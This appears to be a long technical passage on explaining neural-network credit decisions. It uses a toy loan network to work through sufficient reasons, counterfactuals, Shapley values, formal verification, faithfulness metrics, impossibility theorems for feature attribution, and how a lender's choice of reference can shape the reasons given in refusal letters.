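Researchers also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation. In the logical terms of *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the entries in S are consistent with the model's rules and, together with those rules, entail the prediction. All four of A's entries together trivially form a sufficient reason, so the useful sufficient reasons are minimal, meaning that removing any single entry breaks the guarantee.

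Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual way to find one. The algorithm starts with every entry and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping an entry only if the guarantee fails without it. For A, in the order U, H, D, I:

1. Without U, a record with U = 0 scores −0.5, an approval. Keep U.
2. Without H, a record with H = 0 also scores −0.5. Keep H.
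3. Without D, the lowest possible score is 4 + 2.5 − 6 = 0.5, a refusal. Drop D.
4. Without I as well, a record with D and I at 0 scores −2. Keep I.

The result is {H, U, I}. If the algorithm tries I before D, it drops I and returns {H, U, D}. These are A's only two minimal sufficient reasons, and which one she receives depends on an arbitrary order. In other cases the order also affects the reason's length. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which two features form a minimal reason, although a third feature alone would have been enough.

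In the loan network, lowering an input never raises the score, so checking the lowest values covers all the others. Most networks have no such shortcut, and the analyst needs a solver. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes how to turn a ReLU unit into constraints. If z is the unit's weighted sum, the solver must find numbers a and s such that

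z = a − s, a ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and at least one of a and s is 0.

The number a is then the unit's output. To test {H, U, D}, the analyst sets those three inputs to 1, lets I take any value from 0 to 1, and asks the solver for a record with a score of 0 or less. The constraints force a = 1 in the unit that combines H and U, so the score is 1 + 2.5I, which is never below 1. No approved record exists, which proves the guarantee. When the analyst tests {H, U}, the solver finds D = I = 0, an approved record and therefore a counterfactual.

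### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

That failed proof illustrates a general duality. A set of entries guarantees the decision exactly when no change to the remaining entries can reverse it. A guaranteeing set must therefore contain at least one entry from every set that A could change to get an approval. Otherwise, she could get an approval without changing any of the guaranteeing entries.

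A's smallest reversing sets are {U}, {H} and {D, I}. A sufficient reason must contain at least one entry from each of these sets, so the smallest sufficient reasons are {H, U, D} and {H, U, I}. Likewise, a reversing set must contain at least one entry from each sufficient reason, and the smallest sets that do so are {U}, {H} and {D, I}. An auditor with a complete list of either kind can calculate the other without running the network again, provided that both lists allow the inputs the same range of values.

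### The logical case against Shapley values

H and U are in every sufficient reason for A's refusal, while D and I are each in only one. Yet when A is compared with F, whose inputs are all 0, H and U have the lowest Shapley values, 2 each against 3 for D and 2.5 for I.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a stronger claim. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it is in no minimal sufficient reason, and argue that for some classifiers Shapley values give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones. All four of A's entries are relevant in this sense, so her case only hints at the problem. An invented lender with two yes-or-no entries, P and Q, shows it in full:

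| P | Q | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Approval |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Refusal |

For an applicant with both entries at 1, P alone guarantees a refusal, and changing Q makes no difference. If all four records are equally common, the average score is 1.5. Learning P first lowers her expected score from 1.5 to 1, while learning it after Q raises it from 0.5 to 1. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so P gets 0. Learning Q first lowers her expected score by 1, and learning it second does nothing, so Q gets −0.5.

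Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) stress in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that earlier criticisms concerned tools that approximate Shapley values, while theirs applies to the exact values, so better estimates would not solve the problem.

A defender can reply that the Shapley values correctly measure average effect on the expected score. That effect is zero for P, and no Shapley theorem establishes that the values identify what guarantees a decision.

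Another reply keeps Shapley's formula and changes the payoff. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) mentions proposals to combine Shapley values with sufficient reasons. One way is to set v(S) to 1 if the entries in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. P then gets 1 and Q gets 0. In A's case, H and U get 5/12 each because they are in both sufficient reasons, and D and I get 1/12 each because they are in one each. The new values no longer show that missed payments added more points than inquiries did.

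The critique also proves only that such classifiers exist, and it does not show how often trained networks behave like the invented lender. According to *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, the original demonstration enumerated every possible function, which is feasible only for a few features. Sufficient reasons have a weakness too. Their guarantee must hold even for combinations of inputs that no customer has, so one unrealistic combination can force a reason to include an entry it could otherwise omit.

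### How large a network a solver can handle

Checking one set of entries is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. To save work, verifiers first calculate bounds. With H, U and D fixed at 1 and I between 0 and 1, the loan network's score must lie between 1 and 3.5, which settles the question. In deeper networks, simple bounds become too loose. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but bounding the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a unit that could be either on or off and bounds each case separately, so twenty such units can produce about a million cases.

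De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured what this costs for image classifiers. Their algorithm reuses earlier case splits and looks for counterexamples near those that previous searches came close to finding. These are its average times for one image on a single graphics processor:

| ReLU activations in the network | Ordinary sufficient reason | Version that separates undecided pixels |
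|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 to 26 seconds | not tested |
| 100 | 14 to 48 seconds | not tested |
| 24,600 | 45 minutes to 2.5 hours | 10 to 19 minutes |
| 230,000 | 4 to 7 hours | 74 to 109 minutes |

The ranges cover different image collections, and the figures for the largest network come from only three images per collection. There is also a loss of quality that the ranges don't show. On handwritten digits, the ordinary reason for the largest network contained 452 of 784 pixels on average. The verifier ran out of time on every one of these pixels, so the algorithm kept them to be safe, without proof that any was necessary. The alternative version labels such pixels as undecided and lets them vary in later checks. It found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided.

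All these guarantees cover only small changes. Depending on the experiment, the pixels outside the reason could vary by 1 to 25 per cent of the brightness range. Such a limit can leave an explanation with no content. If each of A's inputs could move by at most 0.1, her score could not fall below 3.5 − 0.1 × (4 + 4 + 3 + 2.5) = 2.15. The refusal would be certain without fixing any input, so the smallest sufficient reason would be the empty set.

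Other researchers reduce computing time by accepting weaker or indirect proofs. Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any sufficient reason for it is also sufficient for the original. They also found that faster methods that only sample other inputs usually returned sets that were not sufficient. Boumazouza and colleagues use bounds to discard many pixels at once. On one traffic-sign classifier, their method took 7.4 seconds, compared with 185 for an earlier method, and returned 322 pixels instead of 338, but it did not guarantee that the set was minimal. Adding that guarantee raised the total to 138 seconds. On another of their four networks, their method returned larger sets than the earlier one. They also report the first formal explanations for a small residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers, on the CIFAR-10 collection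 of photographs.

Verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) acknowledges. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) used a modified language model the size of GPT-2, but proved claims only about a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, and only for a specified set of 1,280 prompts.

A credit model can be much easier to check than an image model. If its features have only a few possible values, an analyst can try every combination without a verifier. That takes 16 runs for the on/off version of the loan network and about a million for a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs. If the inputs are continuous and the lender wants a guarantee over their full range, the verifier can't use the small radius that kept the image experiments manageable, and it may have to split more units. It would still have far fewer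 inputs to test than an image has pixels.

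## How faithfulness is measured

Running the network once shows whether a counterfactual is true, and a solver can prove that certain entries guarantee a refusal. An attribution, or a letter that only names two reasons, is a less definite claim, so researchers have devised scores for how faithful such an explanation is. Most of them involve changing some inputs and comparing the network's response with the response the explanation implies.

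### Removing the named inputs, or keeping only them

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two widely used scores in 2020, for explanations that pick out words in a text. If R is the set of inputs that an explanation names and s is the network's score for the decision, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the real reasons should weaken the decision, and low sufficiency, because those reasons should support the decision without the other inputs. The original versions of both measures use the probability of the predicted class. Log-odds are easier to follow and rank A's explanations in the same order as probabilities do.

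To remove one of A's entries, the analyst sets it to 0, the value that F has. Three letters that each name two reasons then score as follows:

| Reasons in the letter | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use and missed payments (U, D) | −3.5 | 7 | −3 | 6.5 |
| Missed payments and inquiries (D, I) | −2 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Short history and card use (H, U) | −0.5 | 4 | −2 | 5.5 |

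The letter about U and D has the best comprehensiveness, and the letter about D and I has the best sufficiency. Both results are correct. The ranking reverses because card use (U) and credit history (H) add 4 points only when both are present. Removing U alone takes away all 4, so a letter that names U gets full credit for them under comprehensiveness. Under sufficiency, keeping U without H restores none of them.

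The same thing happens with rankings of inputs. A deletion curve records the score as the analyst removes the inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, and a good ranking makes it fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from the reference and restores the inputs in the same order, and a good ranking makes it rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve. The average of the five scores does the same job for A:

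| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Average (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, D, I, H | 3.5, −0.5, −3.5, −6, −6 | −2.5 | −6, −6, −3, −0.5, 3.5 | −2.4 |
| D, I, U, H | 3.5, 0.5, −2, −6, −6 | −2.0 | −6, −3, −0.5, −0.5, 3.5 | −1.3 |

The ranking with card use at the top does better on deletion, and the one with missed payments at the top does better on insertion. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop in the model's score instead of the score that remains. It gives the same order as deletion if both replace the inputs in the same way.

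### Comparing an attribution with the network's response

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the sizes of the numbers in an attribution. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses them to predict how the score will change. If φ is the attribution and the analyst subtracts a perturbation I from the input, then

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

The term φ · I is the drop that the attribution predicts, and the rest is the actual drop. The analyst chooses which perturbations to average over, and lower values are better.

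Suppose each perturbation sets one of A's entries to 0. The actual drops for U, H, D and I are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The gradient list contains the same numbers, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley list compared with F is 2, 2, 3, 2.5, which is wrong by 2 for both U and H, so its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. But if the analyst uses only the perturbation that sets all four entries to 0, the actual drop is 9.5. The Shapley list sums to 9.5, so its infidelity is 0, while the gradient list sums to 13.5, so its infidelity is 16.

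Another measure, faithfulness correlation, tests whether the network's score drops most when the analyst removes the inputs with the largest attributions. The analyst removes many sets of inputs, all the same size, and correlates the drop for each set with the sum of its attributions. When she removes A's entries one at a time, the correlation is 1 for the gradient list and −0.75 for the Shapley list. When she removes them in pairs, it is −0.34 and 0.45, respectively. A report that one method beat another on infidelity or faithfulness correlation therefore means little unless the reader also knows what the analyst removed.

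Shanklin and colleagues prove that these conflicts can arise even in a simple model with four inputs, where raising an input never lowers the score. They compare three attributions of one prediction using infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and each metric ranks a different one first.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing inputs can also produce cases unlike any in the network's training data. The loan network's formula is simple enough to trust for any combination of inputs, but a large network may behave erratically on a photograph full of grey holes. Its score may then drop because of the holes themselves, even if nothing important was removed.

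In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. The image classifier ResNet-50 was right on 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

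Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The analyst replaces the pixels that an attribution ranks highest in every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting, on three collections of photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the attributions of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

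Retraining also creates a problem, because the new networks are not the one whose decision needs explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore measures whether a method finds the key features of a dataset more than whether it explains the original network. Suppose everyone in one district has missed payments and nobody elsewhere has. If the bank removes D and retrains, the new network can use the postcode instead and lose no accuracy. The test would suggest that missed payments were unimportant, although they added 3 to A's score in the original network. Hooker and colleagues knew redundant inputs could have this effect. They recommend removing inputs in stages and looking for the sharp fall in accuracy when the last redundant one is removed. Even then, ROAR gives one result for a whole dataset, so a bank could not use it to judge A's letter.

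ROAR also favours attribution maps that remove pixels in patches, because removing a patch destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them, which groups the removed pixels into patches. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet one type of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's faults. Song and colleagues also removed half of each bird photograph without using the network to choose the pixels. Retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent when they formed a single random rectangle.

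### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether attributions explain the particular model they are applied to. They kept the inputs the same and replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, which should change any attribution that depends on what the network has learned.

On the loan network, an analyst could replace the outgoing weights 4, 3 and 2.5 with 1, −2 and 0.5. A's gradient list would change from 4, 4, 3, 2.5 to 1, 1, −2, 0.5, so the gradient passes the test. The display of her hidden activations would stay the same, so it fails.

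Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels, then compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels.

- The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests.
- Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's, failed too.
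- Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the bird in a test photograph remained visible in the maps. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of the input shows through whatever the weights are.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that needs no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye is misleading. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, it could not have shown how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

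*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, which is correct for the trained network. The similarity would then come from the task. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps for untrained networks covered both photographs, while for the trained network the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso.

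This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but on the ordinary photographs that Adebayo and colleagues used, a reader still could not tell a trained network's map from a random network's. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but worry that it is too weak, since both methods pass when the tasks are suitable. Passing also proves little in general, because a method that reversed the sign of every gradient would depend on the weights just as much, yet it would show A's missed payments as counting in her favour.

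### Tests with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld could judge the maps because they had designed the task and knew which photograph mattered. Hooker and colleagues used the same idea to check ROAR. They generated data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the useless inputs at the top. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed inputs in that order without retraining, so this ranking would have passed an ordinary removal test. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

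Knowing the task does not guarantee knowing how the network performs it. The classifier for pairs of photographs was right about 77 per cent of the time, and when it was wrong it may have been responding to the baboon. The loan network leaves no such doubt, because anyone can read off what each part did. A method that fails on a network like this is demonstrably faulty, but one that succeeds may still fail on a larger network, so the test is better at ruling methods out than at approving them.

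But the bank cannot decide whether to name U and D or D and I just by knowing every weight. The table of letters used the exact formula throughout, and the letter that scored best on comprehensiveness was still not the one that scored best on sufficiency.

### How often methods and metrics disagree

Such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

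A low correlation between two explanations does not show that either is wrong. For A, the gradient list and the Shapley list (compared with F) have a rank correlation of −0.78, although both are correct. Metrics disagree for similar reasons. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2020 Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for image explanations and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

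*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that compared explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets of tabular data, the kind lenders use. Feature ablation replaces one input at a time with a baseline value and records how much the output changes. The models were logistic regressions and two kinds of decision-tree ensemble, so the study provides no direct evidence about neural networks.

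On a faithfulness score from −1 to 1, feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99, depending on the group of models and cases. KernelSHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50. Pereira and colleagues suspect that ablation scored so well because it works much like the metric, which also perturbs features and records the change. For A, ablation gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, the drops from removing each entry on its own. A metric that also removes one entry at a time will always give this list a perfect correlation, and it gives the Shapley list −0.75. This result shows that the two calculations match, and it would not help the bank decide which list to send.

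The three methods scored almost the same on selectivity, which is measured by removing inputs in order of importance. In one group of models, their averages were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50. Pereira and colleagues also measured how much each explanation changed when the inputs shifted slightly. LIME was the most stable, with an average change of 0.18 in one group, compared with 1.36 for KernelSHAP. But a stable explanation can be unfaithful. If a bank gave every applicant the same two reasons, its explanations would be perfectly stable even if they were wrong.

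Explanations did not reliably improve as the models became more accurate, so a bank cannot take a model's good predictions as evidence that the explanations of its decisions are good. LIME and KernelSHAP each used only 200 altered copies of a case, even though one dataset had 1,776 features. More copies might have improved their results.

### Faithful to which claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect such disagreements, because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. Anyone evaluating an explanation has to decide three things that the word "faithful" leaves open: what the explanation claims about the model, which changed inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results into one judgement.

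They rewrote eight published metrics in this form. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether an attribution predicts how far the score will move. Comprehensiveness and AOPC test whether the decision depends on the named inputs, while sufficiency and insertion test whether those inputs are enough to support it. AOPC and comprehensiveness score each comparison in the same way and differ only in which comparisons they make.

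According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither rival ideas of faithfulness nor imperfect measurement of a single quantity is the main reason the metrics disagree. All eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, since they score an explanation using the model's outputs for the original and changed inputs. Each metric also defines its own quantity exactly, so even with perfect measurement, the letter about U and D would have a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of 6.5. Shanklin and colleagues add that accuracy requires a definite claim, which a bare list of reasons does not make.

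If they are right, the bank should look for a metric that fits the purpose of its letter, rather than for a single correct metric. A test that gives a map a better score after someone blurs it is still flawed, whatever the map is meant to show. The framework covers only attributions and sets of named inputs, and it leaves out ROAR because ROAR changes the model.

Their conclusion could be abused, since a bank might choose whichever metric gives its refusal notices the best score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask for each choice of metric to be justified by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose. They tried this on a procedure that a bank had proposed for its refusal notices.

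### How one bank proposed to pick reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, described a way to choose the principal reasons that US lenders must give. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Calculate the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference.
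3. Divide the difference among the inputs by Shapley value, giving absent inputs the reference's values.
4. Name the inputs with the largest shares.

They demonstrated it on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. The model was a neural network with ten inputs, built so that its estimate of risk could never fall when, for example, the number of missed payments rose. For a refused applicant with a default probability of 86 per cent, the largest shares were 31 per cent for the number of overdue accounts, 29 per cent for the amount overdue and 27 per cent for the age of her credit history. The first two both concern overdue debts, so a letter giving only the top two reasons would have repeated much the same reason.

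Nair and colleagues therefore grouped closely correlated inputs and gave each group one share. This also avoids some unrealistic mixtures of inputs. Overdue debts now had 76 per cent and credit age 30 per cent, with small negative shares for other groups. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes, however, that a group's share doesn't identify the entry to name in the notice. A large share for revolving credit could come from high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

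The procedure, applied to A with F as the reference, produces a two-reason letter naming D and I, the factors with the largest Shapley values. Yet correcting U alone would reverse the refusal, while correcting D or I alone would not. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point. If the lender had the wrong figure for her card use, the letter would give her no reason to check it. A four-reason letter could name every factor here, but a real credit model has more than four.

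Shanklin and colleagues proved that choosing the largest Shapley shares is the same as maximising a particular correlation, which can also serve as a faithfulness test. The analyst replaces various sets of factors with the reference's values and correlates the drop in the score with the fraction of the letter's reasons that she replaced. She gives the most weight to sets that contain a single factor or all but one. For A, the correlation is 0.69 for the letter about D and I, 0.60 for U and D, and 0.43 for H and U. Choosing the largest shares always produces the best letter by this test, so a bank that chooses its reasons this way can't use the result as independent evidence of faithfulness.

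### Which of the procedure's choices the setting supports

Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to choose a reference tied to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her. The official commentary's first example compares her with people who only just passed, and the notice should show her where she fell short. These reasons favour a reference near the boundary between refusal and approval. The procedure allows such a reference, but the demonstration used a much safer one, with a default probability of 1.6 per cent against a cut-off of 25 per cent.

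This choice would change A's letter, because all 4 points go to card use when the reference is E, who is much closer to the boundary than F. But all 4 go to short history if the reference is an equally close applicant who is like A except for a long credit history. Requiring only that the reference be near the boundary does not determine which of the two to use. Nair and colleagues mention two other difficulties with using the nearest approved point: the boundary is itself estimated from data, and a reference that differs for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* points out more generally that shares can add up exactly even when the reference is inappropriate.

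How to treat inputs that act together is an open question. Dividing the 4 points between H and U avoids counting those points twice, which is a good reason to use Shapley values if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. US rules don't specify that meaning. They require the lender to disclose the actual principal reasons but not how much each contributed, and they give no rule for joint effects.

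The notice is also supposed to help people correct errors and improve their applications. That is a reason to rank each factor by how much the score would change if only that factor changed, which puts U and H first at 4 points each. But this rule fails for a different kind of network. If a lender's network adds 4 points for missed payments, a recent bankruptcy or both, and an applicant has both, correcting only one leaves the 4 points in place. Both factors therefore get 0, and neither appears in the letter. Shapley values would give them 2 each.

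## Proven limits and deliberate manipulation

An applicant who reads that card use has an attribution of 2 will probably conclude that using less of her credit limit would lower her score. In the loan network, applicant A would be right. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the attribution alone does not justify this conclusion when the method is Shapley values, integrated gradients or any other with two particular properties.

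One property is completeness, the rule that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference. The other is linearity. If a model just adds up a separate function of each input, linearity requires each input to get the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

### Three lenders who look only at card use

Three hypothetical lenders show how the proof works. Each scores applicants only on U, the fraction of their card limit they use. The applicant uses half her limit (U = 0.5), and the reference customer uses none (U = 0). Because U is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the score at U = 0.5 minus the score at U = 0.

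| Lender | Formula for the score | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Attribution | Effect of using slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4U − 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Score rises |
| 2 | 6U − 1 up to U = 0.4, then 3 − 4U | −1 | 1 | 2 | Score falls |
| 3 | 3 − 6U up to U = 0.4, then 4U − 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | Score rises |

All three refuse her. Card use has the same attribution for lenders 1 and 2, but a small increase in it would hurt her with one and help her with the other. Anyone who uses more than 40 per cent of their limit gets the same treatment from lenders 1 and 3, but the two lenders' attributions for card use have opposite signs.

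The general proof uses the same construction. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the applicant and extend the curve with straight lines outside that neighbourhood. Tilting the lines lets them give the input any attribution they want, whether the reference is one customer or an average over many. The result extends by linearity to models with more inputs, because they can build a model that adds up one such curve for each input.

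Suppose someone has a rule for deciding from an attribution whether the score rises or falls with card use. Let p be the rule's chance of being right on the rising network where it does worst, and q its chance on the falling network where it does worst. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin is right half the time for each lender (0.5 + 0.5), and always answering "rises" is right every time for Lender 1 and never for Lender 2 (1 + 0). A rule that answers "rises" 90 per cent of the time for Lender 1 must do the same for Lender 2, where it is right only 10 per cent of the time. The same bound applies to any other pair of behaviours a user wants to tell apart, such as depending on an input and ignoring it.

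The theorem requires two conditions. Part of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and the possible models must include those with straight-line extensions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a reference. The gradient is 4 for Lender 1 and −4 for Lender 2, so it distinguishes the two. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient can always distinguish a network that responds to an input from one that hardly does, whereas methods that are both complete and linear can fail at this however small the changes are.

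Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as a different claim, that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

One study of eligibility rules for cancer trials inferred from Shapley values close to zero that a rule had no effect on the measure of patient survival. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this does not follow in general, because the output can be very sensitive to an input whose Shapley value is 0.

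### Worst cases and ordinary networks

Training might rarely produce networks like Lenders 2 and 3, which a worst-case result does not rule out. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, using one-input models of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the reference data, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope for between 25 and 50 per cent of the models.

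They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three image collections. For 20 test cases per network, they raised and lowered each input separately by up to a tenth of its range to see whether raising it raised the output and how much the output depended on it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these effects about as well as chance in almost every experiment. On some tables, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies) did much better. On images, all the methods were close to chance, though the test treated each pixel as a separate input, and a single pixel may affect the output very little.

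A user who knows more about the model can escape the theorem's limit. For example, all these methods give correct answers if the model is linear. A bank could also build its network so that the score never falls as card use rises, which rules out Lenders 2 and 3 before anyone calculates an attribution.

The other option is to test the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether using more credit would hurt the applicant can run each lender's formula at 0.4 and 0.6 and compare the results. Broader questions take more runs. For example, an analyst might want to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5 per cent can move a classifier's output by more than 1 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed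 grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found a limit that also applies to the gradient. They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient, all fit a linear model g to the network f around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs count as the neighbourhood and in whether g must match the network's outputs or its slopes.

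Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs:

d = min over g of max over x of error(f, g, x).

Their theorem states that any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. If the network is itself linear, d is 0 and the conflict disappears.

For the loan network, d is 1 point of log-odds. The formula 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5I − 7, which LIME produced when it weighted all the on/off copies equally, is never wrong by more than 1 point, and no other linear formula has a smaller worst error. The formula for A's region, 4H + 4U + 3D + 2.5I − 10, is exact for her and for everyone whose inputs switch on the same hidden units. But it gives F, whose inputs are all 0, a score of −10 instead of −6. No single linear formula can be both exact around A and within 1 point of the network's score for everyone.

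An explanation may fail in a neighbourhood that doesn't matter to the person who asked for it. A, for example, has no use for a formula that also fits F, so the theorem does not show that her explanation is bad. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation makes no sense until someone has specified the neighbourhood.

### How much an explanation reveals about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what someone learns about a model from an explanation. Before receiving it, the person knows the decision and perhaps the type of model that made it. The explanation rules out models of that type that don't fit it. The researchers call it informative only if the set of possible models is then less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels, than it was before the explanation.

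By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the receiver knows only that the model is a smooth function. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000 × U) to the loan network's score shows why gradients can be uninformative. No score changes by more than 0.001, but the slope for card use can change by up to 10 in either direction. A slope measured at one point could then give almost no information about the network's behaviour a short distance away.

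Explanations become informative when the receiver also knows that the model is simple or changes slowly. Gradients are informative if the slopes and their rate of change are small enough, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees. An explanation can also be informative if the provider guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the applicant.

Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions people can deduce nothing tangible from these explanations, and they doubt that the methods in their current form satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. These conclusions go further than their definition supports. If the bank tells A that it would have approved her had she used an eighth of her card limit, she learns something true and useful, even though the network might treat other applicants in any way at all. Article 86 calls for the main elements of the decision about her. Their result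 is a more serious problem for an auditor who hopes to infer from A's letter how the bank treats everybody else.

### A provider with something to gain

The limits so far apply even when the bank is trying to be helpful. A developer looking for a bug wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that expects a complaint wants one that is hard to dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the bank can usually get one by choosing among reasonable methods, without falsifying anything.

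The choice of reference is enough to do this in A's case. Each of these customers is a plausible comparison, because the bank approved all of them:

| Approved customer used as the reference | A's Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Like A but with unused cards | Card use 4, the rest 0 |
| Like A but with a long credit history | Short history 4, the rest 0 |
| Like A but with no missed payments or inquiries | Missed payments 3, inquiries 2.5, the rest 0 |

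If the bank suspected that its card-use figures were unreliable, it could choose the third customer and write a letter in which every number is correct but card use is never mentioned.

Bordt and colleagues found the same freedom in real data. For each person in the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, they could produce more than 100 different counterfactuals with a common type of model. A provider can also change the explanation by choosing a different model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for those predictions. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

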